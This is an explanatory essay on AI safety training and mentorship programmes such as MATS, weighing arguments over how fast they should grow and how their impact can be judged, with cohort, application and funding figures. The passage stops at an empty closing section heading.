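# AI safety training and mentorship programmes: how fast they should grow and how their impact can be judged

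## What the programmes do and how fast they have grown

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including global catastrophes. Many people enter the field through a training programme, such as an introductory course, a technical bootcamp, or a period of research under someone already in the field. Organisers and funders call running these programmes field-building or capacity-building, because it brings people into the field or improves their skills rather than producing the research directly.

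A fellow (called a "scholar" in older documents) is a participant in a mentored research programme, and a mentor is an experienced researcher who supervises fellows, often without pay. The pipeline is the route from first interest through courses and fellowships to a job, with people dropping out at every stage. A programme's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a graduate would have reached the same job on the same date anyway, the programme had no counterfactual impact on that career.

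### Why the field trains its own people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that in 2022 about 300 people worked full-time in technical AI safety research and another 100 in governance, policy and advocacy. Anyone who wanted to learn the work had to learn it from some of these few hundred people, and most universities had none of them.

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, the large mentored fellowship described below, explained the organisers' reasoning in a forum comment. Training a researcher takes a long time, and many people drop out. Researchers learn much of the skill by apprenticeship because no one has written it down, and few people can serve as mentors. Kidd added that newcomers benefit a good deal from a curriculum and a community. A doctorate also offers most of this, but it takes years and depends on finding a supervisor who works on the subject.

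Marius Hobbhahn took a machine learning master's and began a PhD to prepare for AI safety work, according to Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. He then paused the PhD, joined MATS in early 2023, and went on to found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

MATS started as a side project of full-time Stanford students. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran the early cohorts. The winter 2022 call for SERI MATS advertised seminars, workshops, an academic community and an independent project with a mentor in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend. The programme became a separate nonprofit around the time of its Summer 2024 cohort.

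### The stages of the pipeline

The usual first step is an introductory course. BlueDot Impact runs these online. Participants read set texts and discuss them in small groups with a facilitator, usually alongside a job or a degree. University groups run similar reading courses in person. Kidd took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, an early course of this kind, before he applied to MATS. These courses require little besides time, and mainly teach participants enough to decide whether to go further.

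Technical bootcamps come next for those who want to do empirical research. ARENA, in London, teaches the machine learning engineering that safety experiments need, mostly through coding exercises, and ML4Good runs shorter residential camps. An older bootcamp at Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory in Berkeley, shows how loosely organised this stage could be. Redwood recruited a student named Max as a teaching assistant after a conversation at a retreat, and he had three weeks to learn the material. According to Asya, he had planned to spend three days in the Bay Area but stayed for six weeks, and the teaching led to an internship at Redwood.

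Part-time remote programmes let people try research before they give anything up for it. SPAR, run by Kairos, matches participants with mentors for a research project. AI Safety Camp forms small online teams around a project lead. For many participants, this is the first time anyone experienced reads and criticises their research.

The full-time fellowships require a break from study or employment. Of these, MATS has the fullest public record. Others include the Astra Fellowship, which the research centre Constellation has hosted in Berkeley, and the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which the AI developer Anthropic funds outside researchers and its staff supervise them. The next step after a fellowship is a job at a laboratory, nonprofit, government institute or university, or founding a new organisation.

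Few people pass through these stages in order. MATS's profile *Sunishchal Dev* describes how Dev, a former supply-chain data scientist, entered AI safety through paid tasks for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He joined MATS in Summer 2024, taught at ARENA after that fellowship, and then took up another fellowship at RAND, the policy research institute. Catherine, one of Asya's other cases, went from a university group to a summer research fellowship, then to a second one at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and then to a job at a funder. Several programmes could count people like these as graduates and fairly claim part of the credit.

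### Inside a full-time fellowship

MATS takes applications for seven tracks, including empirical research, theory, policy, systems security and biosecurity. Within a track, each "stream" has one or more mentors and its own research agenda. The organisers compare the application process to applying to PhD supervisors. Anyone who will be 18 by the start date may apply, even without prior experience in AI safety.

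MATS selects applicants for the cohort starting in January 2027 in three stages, according to its site. Applicants first submit their background, written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those on the empirical track who advance then take standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Finally, mentors review applications to their own streams, often with interviews and further work tests, and rank the people they want. A matching process combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own.

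MATS began reviewing applications centrally with the Summer 2026 cohort. Before then, each stream assessed its own applicants, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS selection data published outside MATS's website. For Summer 2026, a language model screened out applicants clearly below a minimum bar, and language models scored the materials of those who remained. Applicants may not use a language model to write any part of the application unless a form explicitly allows it. About 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers, a rate of roughly 5%. The analysis warrants some caution because its commentary on applicants' education contradicts its own table, but its number of offers matches the cohort size MATS announced.

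Fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley but also in London or, in exceptional cases, remotely. On its *Summer 2026* page, MATS promises fellows at least one hour a week with a mentor, and some mentors give two or three. In the stream led by Anthropic researchers, staff pitch projects at the start, and fellows try some out for about a week before receiving their assignments in the second week. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member other than their mentor, who helps with planning and obstacles. Fellows traditionally write a research plan midway and present their results at a closing symposium.

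MATS has made its terms more generous within a single year. For Summer 2026 it offered a stipend of $15,000 for 12 weeks and $12,000 for computing. For Autumn 2026 it kept the stipend at the equivalent rate of $5,000 a month and raised the computing budget to $8,000 a month. For the winter cohort the stipend is $6,400 a month, and the computing budget on technical tracks is up to $16,000 a month, four times the summer rate. MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports an earlier cut in the stipend, from $40 to $30 an hour, which the organisers made after the Summer 2023 cohort on the advice of alumni.

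After the 12-week MATS programme, fellows can apply for a paid extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and about 80% of those who apply get it. For many fellows, MATS amounts to most of a year of paid research, which matters when comparing it with a bootcamp or an evening course.

### How large the field is, and how fast it grows

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 non-technical ones by 2025. The total was 400 three years earlier, so the field grew by about 40% a year. The same analysis fits a curve to the years since 2010 and finds that technical staff grew by 21% a year and the number of technical organisations by 24%. A straight line fits the non-technical staff numbers about as well as any other curve.

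These rates differ because both methods are flawed. The 2022 and 2025 totals come from separate counts, so comparing them may overstate growth by treating organisations that the first count missed as new. The fitted curve appears to project each organisation's present headcount back to the year it was founded, which makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. The true rate is probably between 21% and 40%.

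The total is uncertain too. The author found organisations by web search with the help of an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. This method leaves out people who work on safety in ordinary university departments or under another label. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley 10 technical workers, but one of its own staff estimates about 18. The list also overcounts in places. It includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, and counts MATS's own employees as technical workers. The count is best read as a rough census of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations.

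On this estimate, the 68 active technical organisations average about nine workers each, and a MATS cohort of 120 equals about a fifth of the whole technical workforce. The programmes may be able to teach cohorts of that size even if there are not enough posts for them.

### How fast MATS has grown

The first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022* page. The next cohort, described on the *Winter 2023* page, had nearly twice as many fellows, including Hobbhahn. By Summer 2024 he had returned as a mentor and supervised Dev, so at least some of the growth in mentors comes from the programme's graduates. The *Summer 2025* page reports that 115 people applied to be mentors for that cohort, about twice the number who took part. Figures for Summer 2023 come from Longterm Wiki, a secondary compilation, and application counts from 2024 onward from the unsigned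 selection analysis.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Applications | Source for cohort size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | – | MATS |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | – | MATS |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 461 | Longterm Wiki |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | – | Rocket and colleagues |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 1,184 | MATS |
| Winter 2024–25 | – | – | 878 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1,454 | MATS |
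| Winter 2026 | – | – | 1,296 | – |
| Summer 2026 | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) | 2,210 | MATS |

The MATS cohort has almost quadrupled in size in four years. MATS also runs cohorts more often: it described itself as a twice-yearly programme in 2025 and moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. The first autumn cohort began on 28 September, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, which does not give the cohort's size. The total that MATS advertises rose from 446 fellows in its call for Summer 2026 to 631 alumni in its call for Winter 2027.

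Growth has been slow only relative to demand. Between Summer 2024 and Summer 2026, applications grew by 87% and places by a third, so the share of applicants who got a place fell from about 8% to about 5%. It had been 13% in Summer 2023. An application takes only a few hours, so the number of people who could do the work may not have risen as much as applications did. But when the acceptance rate was still about 15%, Kidd remarked that many of the people MATS turned away were very proficient researchers or engineers, some of whom had already done safety research.

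The number of mentors at MATS has grown much faster than the number of fellows. There were more than four fellows per mentor in Summer 2022, and MATS planned for 1.2 in Summer 2026. Part of the fall may reflect how streams now work, since several mentors can share one project and a co-mentor may do much less than the main mentor. Even so, MATS added fewer than the four places per additional mentor that the 2022 ratio would have given.

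### Who pays

MATS is free for fellows and funded largely by philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a large funder of this work. Asya writes that its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025 and has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's grantmaking capacity for AI. Its biggest grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation and LISA, the London office that houses several safety programmes.

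Training programmes receive only part of the $150 million, which also supports career advice at 80,000 Hours, conferences, university groups and journalism. The team also covers other global catastrophic risks, though it now works mostly on AI. Still, it helps to fund programmes at nearly every stage of the pipeline, from the introductory course to the full-time fellowship, so a change in its view of how fast they should grow would affect most of them at once.

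## The case for gradual expansion

Kidd (2025) says in *AI safety undervalues founders* that some AI safety grantmakers have deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations. He thinks this generally discourages people from building things the field needs. As background, he mentions an influential 2022 memo that argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the quality of the field.

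### Where the view comes from

Kidd does not name the memo's author, but he may have meant Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. Habryka wrote *On funding, trust relationships, and scaling our community [PalmCone memo]* (2022) for a private conference of people active in AI alignment and in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and that helped to popularise AI safety. The date and subject fit, but the match is not certain.

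Habryka compared the community to a startup that has found a product people want. As such a company matures, it tends to become rigid, internal tensions grow, and it responds less well to crises. He thought the community had entered this stage "whether we want it or not", at least in how it built trust and took in new people. It had become well known and had visible money, including newly announced funding from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed later that year. People have more reason to pretend that they share a community's aims once it has money and status to give them. Habryka called his model vague and doubted how well it fits even startups.

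Effective altruists had by then argued for years about how fast their movement should grow. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how someone who has found a good way to help the world should divide their effort between doing it and persuading others to join. He thought the answer depended on how well established the work was. In global poverty, recruiting might do more good than direct work for most people. In a promising area without a track record, the best way to recruit might be to do direct work that shows progress is possible. AI safety in 2022 was much closer to the second case, because its few hundred researchers had no proven method to teach newcomers.

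Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, gave a different reason for restraint. Complicated ideas lose detail when they spread through media that cannot convey it. Vaughan's example was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. Supporters had developed the idea in a philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis, and had considered questions such as who would otherwise take the job. The press turned it into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Readers came away with an idea that was related to the original but importantly different.

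Vaughan judged a medium by how many ideas it can carry and in what depth, whether people get feedback, and whether the setting helps them change their minds. A political argument on Twitter does badly on all of these criteria, while a long conversation or a conference lasting several days does well. The Centre for Effective Altruism, where Vaughan published the essay, became sceptical of mass media partly for this reason. *Responses and Testimonies on EA Growth* reports that the movement as a whole also became less of a mass movement when it turned from recruiting donors to recruiting talent.

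A MATS fellowship is a very good medium by Vaughan's measure, because fellows work closely with experienced researchers for months. The fidelity model is therefore a reason to be careful with mass advertising and thinly staffed courses, but it is a reason against expanding the fellowship only if growth would leave fellows with less contact with experienced people.

### How MATS answered its critics

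By 2023 critics were accusing AI safety programmes of growing the field too fast. They said that programmes produce more aspiring researchers than the field has jobs for, and that some graduates end up in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. They also thought that naive or overly deferential newcomers weaken the field's thinking. Kidd replied for MATS in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, accepting that these concerns were real and important and explaining what MATS was doing about each.

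MATS pointed out that three of its alumni had created jobs for others by starting teams or organisations, including Apollo Research. It expected more funders and employers to arrive as interest in AI grew. It also offered a four-month extension, because two months are sometimes too short to tell who is promising. MATS still counted graduates who returned to academia or industry as successes if they did more alignment-relevant work or gained skills for a later safety job.

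The extension was the only part of this that MATS controlled. The rest was a forecast that jobs would appear and a definition of success that did not require getting one. Both may be reasonable, but the reply gave a critic who thought the field was short of jobs in 2023 little reason to expect that MATS would shrink its cohorts if the jobs did not appear.

MATS responded more fully to the concern that it might contribute to capabilities research. Its typical fellow was already a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and would probably have gone into AI anyway. MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety and effective altruism channels. It also deliberately made itself less attractive than the alternatives by paying much less than an industry internship, though more than an academic post, and by asking applicants to engage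 seriously with hard questions about AI safety. Unlike Redwood Research's bootcamp, it required background knowledge equivalent to the AI Safety Fundamentals course.

MATS has since loosened some of these safeguards and now invites applications from people without experience in AI safety. It had already begun to advertise more widely in 2023, through a Twitter post and a mention on Rob Miles's AI safety channels on YouTube and TikTok. Kidd expected this to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat, but had not yet seen a large influx from these sources.

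MATS also judged that one additional typical fellow working on safety would offset five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers do work of little consequence, such as image generation, and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. If five members of a cohort of 60 went into capabilities research, which is the top of the range that MATS considered and thought very unlikely, by this estimate they would cancel the work of at most one of the other 55.

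The exchange rate is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend much on its exact value. If the other 55 all worked on safety, the cohort would be harmful overall only if each of the five did more than eleven times as much harm as a typical safety researcher does good. The five could do that much harm if they were much more influential than typical capabilities researchers, for example because they joined a leading AI company and did well there. The cohort could also be harmful overall if most of the 55 did work of little value.

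MATS discouraged deference by telling fellows to "download but don't defer" when they learned their mentors' views. It also invited seminar speakers who disagreed with each other. Fellows mostly shared offices with their own stream, so MATS mixed the streams in housing and discussion groups. A month into the in-person phase, each fellow had to submit a research plan that described the threat they were working on, how the project would help, and what they would produce by when. Several fellows switched mentors when their interests changed.

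These measures deal with deference better than with naivety. A fellow who relies less on a mentor may rely more on other fellows, who know little more than the fellow does. The main protection against naive views was the entry requirements, which MATS has loosened.

In a comment under the post, Kidd wrote that MATS's policy since Summer 2022 had been to "parallelize" AI safety "as much as is prudent, given the available mentorship and scholarly talent". This meant having many people pursue different lines of research at once, rather than a few people working through one question after another. Kidd thought careful serial work would be wiser if advanced AI were a long way off, because rapid growth carries the risks that the critics described, but he expected advanced AI fairly soon. MATS and its critics therefore agreed about the kinds of harm that growth could do, and much of their disagreement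 about pace came from different views of how much time was left.

### Newcomers need time to learn

Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, gained many new student users every September. They did not know its customs, but they were few compared with existing users and soon learned. From about 1993, commercial internet providers brought in newcomers all year round, too many for the existing users to teach, and the customs changed permanently. People came to call this the Eternal September.

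A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* applied the idea to AI safety, arguing that newcomers need time to absorb the field's knowledge and strategic thinking before they teach the next arrivals, and that they don't get that time if the field grows too fast. The argument depends on the field having knowledge worth preserving and on people learning much of it from each other. Kidd accepts the second point when he says that researchers learn much of their skill by apprenticeship.

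The table shows how the growth rate affects the field's mix of new and existing members. It assumes that nobody leaves and that everyone already there at the start of the year can teach.

| Annual growth | Existing members per newcomer | Share with under one year's experience | Share with under two years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 4.8 | 17% | 32% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 29% | 49% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 75% |
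| 200% | 0.5 | 67% | 89% |

The top two rows span the likely growth of the field's full-time workforce. The bottom two match the growth of the leading AI companies, which Kidd says have grown two- to threefold each year. Nobody appears to have established what rate of growth is dangerous. Two or three existing members for each newcomer sounds manageable if most of them are willing to teach, but many are recent arrivals themselves. At 40% growth, about half of the field has been in it for less than two years.

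Programmes can also take in people much faster than employers do. Kidd reports that the remote programme SPAR accepted about 300 people in one round in 2025. That was about half the size of the field's full-time technical workforce. Many of those 300 will not stay in the field, and some will already have been through other programmes. But while they take part, they need advice from the same experienced people.

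The shortage of knowledgeable teachers is probably worse at the introductory stage. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post first drafted in December 2022, observes that many field-builders are not experts in AI safety or machine learning but do the work because they believe the issue is important. Some of their participants come to share this belief without fully understanding the reasons for it or hearing strong counterarguments. If some of them go on to run the next course, their misunderstandings can spread with no researcher nearby to correct them.

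The commenter who raised the Eternal September gave several reasons not to rely on later programmes to turn away people who have not learned enough. Selection takes money and skilled people's time, and selectors who must cut a large pool quickly will overlook some good candidates. Late selection also does nothing for the earlier stages. Someone in a local reading group needs capable peers to improve, so a weaker group may produce fewer people who could pass a later programme's tests.

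The same commenter suspected that AI safety research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce most of the value. If so, a programme that adds fifty average researchers but puts off two exceptional ones could leave the field worse off. The commenter thought the best people look for a high density of talent rather than a large field. This is plausible but is the most speculative part of the argument, since there is little evidence about why exceptional researchers join the field or stay away.

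### Rejected applicants put pressure on selection

Habryka, commenting on the same post, doubted that programmes could expand recruitment and rely on selection to protect quality. He argued that when a field attracts many people and turns most of them away, those people become adversaries. They think they deserve resources they are not getting, so they have a reason to make themselves look better than they are. This adds noise to nearly every method of judging talent. In the worst case, organised groups try to weaken the field's judgement so they can get in.

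Habryka compared the result to a lemons market. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a bad one, a "lemon", but the buyer does not. Buyers will pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average gets worse. He thinks this applies directly to grants and programme applications. Applicants know whether they really care about AI risk, but selectors have to guess. As more applicants learn to write the right things, selectors learn to discount them, and sincere applicants lose their best way of standing out.

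Habryka's historical example is elite universities, which he thinks face pressure to lower admission standards and inflate grades from the many people who would not have been in the university system in earlier decades. He warned that programmes should take particular care with people who have built an identity around belonging to the field, since they lose more if they are rejected. He advised telling people as early as possible when it is not going to work out.

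MATS's pool of rejected applicants has grown from about 400 for Summer 2023 to about 2,100 for Summer 2026. Most of them have probably gone back to other work without resentment. Kidd said he felt little pressure from them to lower MATS's standards, though he acknowledged that such pressure might develop over time or appear elsewhere in the field.

Kidd also pointed out that MATS had become far more selective. It accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022 and 4.3% in Summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). Habryka replied that his own argument assumes a falling acceptance rate, because more competition gives applicants more reason to game the process. He is right that a low acceptance rate does not show that selectors are choosing well, but it does not show the opposite either, and he himself said that MATS's selection was better than admitting everyone.

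Another commenter, who also works in field-building, observed that investment banks, consulting firms and trading firms attract crowds of ambitious applicants and still seem to hire well. The commenter added that AI safety might find this harder, because a trading firm soon finds out whether a new trader makes money, while a safety organisation may not know for years whether a researcher's work was useful. Someone who is good at appearing useful can last a long time in such a field, and may later select others.

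Habryka's argument seems much stronger for motives than for technical skill. A timed coding test is hard to fake, and practising for it makes an applicant a better programmer, whereas practising writing about AI risk may only make an applicant better at writing about it. A programme that mainly wants engineers could therefore take in a much larger pool of applicants without being fooled very often. The danger is greater for a programme that depends on fellows caring about catastrophic risk, perhaps because it expects them to choose their own research for years afterwards.

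### Influence on careers can backfire

Another commenter on Kidd's post helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety research organisation, to recruit at its AIRCS workshops from 2018 to 2020. In the clearest case of influence the recruiter could remember, a participant seemed uninterested in AI safety at first but had decided to work on it by the end of their conversations. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities research at OpenAI, and has done that work ever since.

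The recruiter called this "paradoxical impact", by analogy with a drug that affects the intended system but in the wrong direction. The recruiter described attempts to change people's careers as "low-information, high-leverage bets". A few hours of conversation can redirect decades of work, which is why field-building looks so attractive. But the recruiter learns very little about the person in that time, and has almost no control over what they do afterwards.

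A bet like this could still be good if the mistakes were random and mostly small, but the recruiter gave two reasons they might not be. First, people who are easy to persuade quickly may also be more confused about strategy, so the next person they talk to may persuade them of something else. Second, there may currently be more easy ways to increase the risks from AI than to reduce them. If so, someone who leaves a programme with new machine learning skills and only a vague wish to help would be more likely to do harm than good.

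Another commenter under Kidd's post objected that AI safety projects carry a different kind of risk from startup investments, because a failed project can do as much damage as a successful one does good. A startup investor can lose no more than they put into each company, so one big success can cover all the failures. The commenter was writing about founders, but the point also applies to the people a programme trains. Kidd disagreed, because he thinks it is fairly hard for most new AI safety organisations to do significant harm, given how much effort the whole economy already puts into making AI more capable.

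The recruiter's story is a single case. The recruiter guessed that the workshops did more good than harm overall, and did not claim that MATS does harm. Still, the argument gives a programme a reason to spend more time on each person before it grows. Staff who have worked with a fellow for three months know far more about them than a recruiter does after an afternoon, and the fellow has also had a chance to think seriously about which jobs would help.

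### Some damage is hard to undo

Growing too fast may be much harder to correct than growing too slowly, which a programme can fix by admitting more people the next year. Graduates become staff, mentors and selectors, sometimes as quickly as Hobbhahn did. This is good for the field if the early graduates were well chosen and well taught. If they were not, they will select and teach the next cohort to the same standard, and by then few people may remember a different one.

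A reputation is also slow to repair. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* includes a model by Cotton-Barratt that separates how much people know about a set of ideas from how favourably they feel towards them. Vaughan used it to argue that careless publicity can win recruits now but reduce the number who join later. Someone who first meets an idea in a crude form may dismiss it and refuse to reconsider. For AI safety, the people lost this way could include senior machine learning researchers. Kidd said in 2023 that MATS would like to attract more of them.

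Leicht raises a similar worry about public campaigning. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that the push for a popular movement is likely to do more harm than good, and complains that MATS now steers young people into it. But his objection is to campaigning, and a programme that trains interpretability researchers could triple in size without doing any.

The argument from irreversible damage is sound but incomplete, because delay also does irreversible harm if researchers are not ready when companies build dangerous systems. Someone who expects those systems in thirty years has time to see how each cohort turns out, but someone who expects them in three can observe only a few cohorts before the training stops mattering.

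### Letting the applicants decide

A selector for the ML4Good camps has given a more practical reason for gradual growth. The selectors keep the bar fixed, so each cohort grows or shrinks with the number of applicants who pass it. They do not need a view about the Eternal September or AI timelines to decide how many people to admit.

Under this rule, how much a rise in applications increases the number of places depends on how good the new applicants are. Suppose 500 people apply and 10% pass, giving a cohort of 50. If wider advertising brings in another 500 people who are just as good, the cohort doubles. If only 2% of the new applicants pass, it grows by just ten people, and the selectors still have to read twice as many applications.

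If MATS had followed the fixed-bar rule between Summer 2024 and Summer 2026, about 3% of the additional applicants would have passed, compared with nearly 8% of the original group. But MATS does not follow the rule, so these figures do not show that the new applicants were weaker. Kidd says the programme's bar has risen with every round, and a shortage of mentors can also limit the number of places.

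A fixed bar is hard to maintain. Selectors and tests change, and people who read a weak batch of applications may start to think that an average application looks good. The rule also leaves open where the bar should be. An applicant just below it might still become a useful researcher, and selectors can't learn how often this happens if they never admit such people.

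## The case for faster expansion

When programmes grow slowly, the field loses work that people would have done if a programme had had room for them, and this loss is hard to see because the work never happens. Kidd and Asya Bergal, both insiders, have argued most fully that the loss is large. Bergal is the Coefficient Giving grantmaker who collected the career stories of Hobbhahn and Catherine.

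### The multiplier argument

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) imagines someone who could spend a little time either on direct work (research or policy) or on persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. If the friend agrees, the recruiter almost doubles their lifetime impact, because they have added a whole career to the field and still have nearly all of their own left.

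Bergal calls this the naive version and says it depends on how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been, and on how easy it is to persuade people who are just as able. Her post is mostly about persuasion. Her team's surveys of people in the field, and her own conversations with them, suggest that career choices are not too haphazard for outsiders to influence reliably. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance. A call with the careers charity 80,000 Hours convinced him he could explore AI safety without first being sure of it, and he later spent a year on internships instead of taking a trading job. Bergal admits that she partly cherry-picked such stories.

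She also thinks a programme or event can change careers without being exceptionally good, whereas most books, blogs and videos reach few people. If she is right, the field can expand faster than it finds outstanding organisers.

Bergal thinks that many of the people whom Apollo, METR, Anthropic's safety teams and similar employers hire at the margin could found or help to lead a field-building organisation, and would do more good there. This is an intuition, and she has no rigorous way to compare field-building with direct work. From 2021 she made grants for both field-building and technical work, then moved to field-building full-time because she judged that team to be several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. She thinks opportunities in technical grantmaking have improved a lot since then.

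80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide, applies the argument to BlueDot Impact. BlueDot has seven staff and has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time in AI safety. If its courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 14 per staff member.

The 10% is an assumption, but the argument holds at a much lower figure. The seven staff could have done direct work instead, so the multiplier exceeds one if the courses raised each graduate's chance of joining by more than 0.7 percentage points. If each staff member would have been ten times as productive as a typical graduate, the threshold rises to 7 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the facilitators' time.

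The figure of nearly 1,000 graduates is harder to accept, because *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found only about 1,100 full-time workers in the whole field. 80,000 Hours probably counts AI safety jobs much more generously than that analysis does, though BlueDot's graduates may make up most of the field. A stricter count would reduce the multiplier proportionally.

A large multiplier in the past also does not guarantee that the next hundred recruits will add as much. The friend Bergal imagines recruiting is as talented as the recruiter and stays for life. A commenter on Kidd's post, whom Kidd calls Jeremy, thinks people overestimate multipliers because recruits tend to drift from the important problem to an easier, useless one. A commenter on Bergal's post asked whether field-builders count the work recruits would otherwise have done, and gave the example of someone with ten years'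 experience of feeding homeless people. One reply mentioned two doctors who left public health and now do exceptional work on AI risk. They may well have been right to move, but a full calculation would subtract what public health lost.

### Kidd's argument against holding organisations back

Kidd reported in *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025) that applications to mentor at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from prospective fellows 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers working in the field grew only 1.25-fold. He wants to make it possible for the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years.

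Growth of 25% a year would make the field about six times larger in eight years. The lower target, a tenfold increase, takes 33% a year, which the field may already be achieving. The upper target, a hundredfold increase, takes 78% a year, and about 44% of the workforce would be in their first year at any time. Growth that fast would heighten concerns about newcomers outnumbering the people who teach them.

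Kidd accepts that grantmakers are sometimes right to limit a particular organisation, but argues that people deciding whether to start something ambitious need some confidence that funders will let it grow if it works. He thinks the field also discourages potential founders by giving researchers more status and often more pay, so people who could build organisations choose research or leave the field.

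The leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If a company doubles in size each year while the safety field grows by 25% a year, the number of safety researchers per company employee falls to about a quarter of its starting level after three years. If the company triples each year, the ratio falls to 7% of its starting level.

Habryka replied that the companies' growth had been bad for the world, and that Kidd seemed to be treating safety as a race against them. He doubted that the applied safety research that is easiest to scale had made any difference to the danger. Kidd agreed that the companies' growth was not good, but thought it was also bad for safety talent to fall behind. He wants researchers to keep reducing the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building a system safely, at every stage of AI development. The falling ratio is therefore a reason to expand faster only if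 additional researchers reduce that cost.

Kidd said he did not really understand the concern about dilution. He would let many people in at the start and keep standards high later, when funders award research grants and programmes such as ARENA and MATS choose participants. Forum moderators could filter out weak posts. As a last resort, funders could shrink the field by cutting grants. Supporters of gradual growth especially doubt that last step, because they think some of the damage would be hard to undo.

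Kidd also argued that total impact can rise even if average quality falls. Suppose 100 researchers each produce 10 units of useful work a year, and 100 newcomers produce 4 units each. The average falls from 10 to 7, but the total rises from 1,000 to 1,400. The gain would disappear only if teaching the newcomers reduced the existing researchers' output by 40%. Anyone who thinks this expansion would be harmful must therefore believe that newcomers take up a great deal of experienced people's time, make their work worse in some other way, or in some cases do active harm. Kidd doubts that the average would fall at all, since most clever people work outside AI safety and academics have only recently begun to recognise it as a proper subject.

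Kidd disagrees with people who think the field has too few good ideas to occupy many more researchers. He lists several areas that he thinks could absorb more people, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and AI control (methods for using a model safely even if it has harmful aims). If ideas are scarce, he would pay more people to look for them, through prizes and incubators for new research agendas, and accept that most attempts will fail.

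A commenter objected that founders should look for problems that nobody is working on instead of starting a fifth company to evaluate AI models. Kidd answered that only three or four sizeable evaluation organisations exist, which is very few to test large models that keep changing. New ones could specialise in biological risks, cyberattacks or manipulation. His answer is convincing for evaluation, because every new model needs testing, but weaker for theoretical research, where a second team may add little unless it has a new idea.

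Kidd describes his post as "hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like". Its growth figures support his claim that researchers enter the field more slowly than people apply to MATS, but they do not show that grantmakers are the cause.

### What hindsight says about MATS

When Bergal asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, about her team's work, he said MATS and Redwood had represented two different philosophies of how to increase technical safety research. He found it very unclear which was better, but thought MATS was at least competitive and had helped to produce a huge amount of research he was glad to have. He added that a rule of thumb that would have advised against working on MATS in its early days seems to have been proved badly wrong.

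Shlegeris has less reason than Kidd to overstate the value of MATS, though Redwood has benefited from it. Adam Kaufman, a member of Redwood's technical staff, first worked there as a MATS fellow.

Kidd thinks MATS is also one of the few field-building projects still going out of the many launched around the summer of 2022. He told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that "everyone was getting their project funded" that summer. Many newcomers moved to the San Francisco Bay Area at the time, but very few found jobs, and Kidd now thinks they came perhaps two years too soon. A grantmaker who was sceptical of every new programme in 2022 would have been right about many of them but wrong about MATS. One success on that scale could still justify the failures, provided that they did little harm beyond wasting money.

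One commenter on Bergal's post argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic arose, loosely speaking, from earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk. The commenter thought that if field-building is blamed for those companies, its record so far is probably strongly negative. Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts the harms so broadly must count the benefits broadly too, including a long public record of taking the problem seriously before it was fashionable. Another participant thought that without the movement, the world would face the same risks with less understanding of them and less time to prepare. This participant expected field-building to speed up AI much less in future than it may have done in the past, because so much money now goes into AI anyway.

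Habryka added that some field-building is predictably extremely good and some predictably extremely bad. His rough test is whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. On this view, a funder should expand some programmes quickly and shut others down, and the total number of fellows is a poor measure of whether the field is growing well.

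### The advocates' interests

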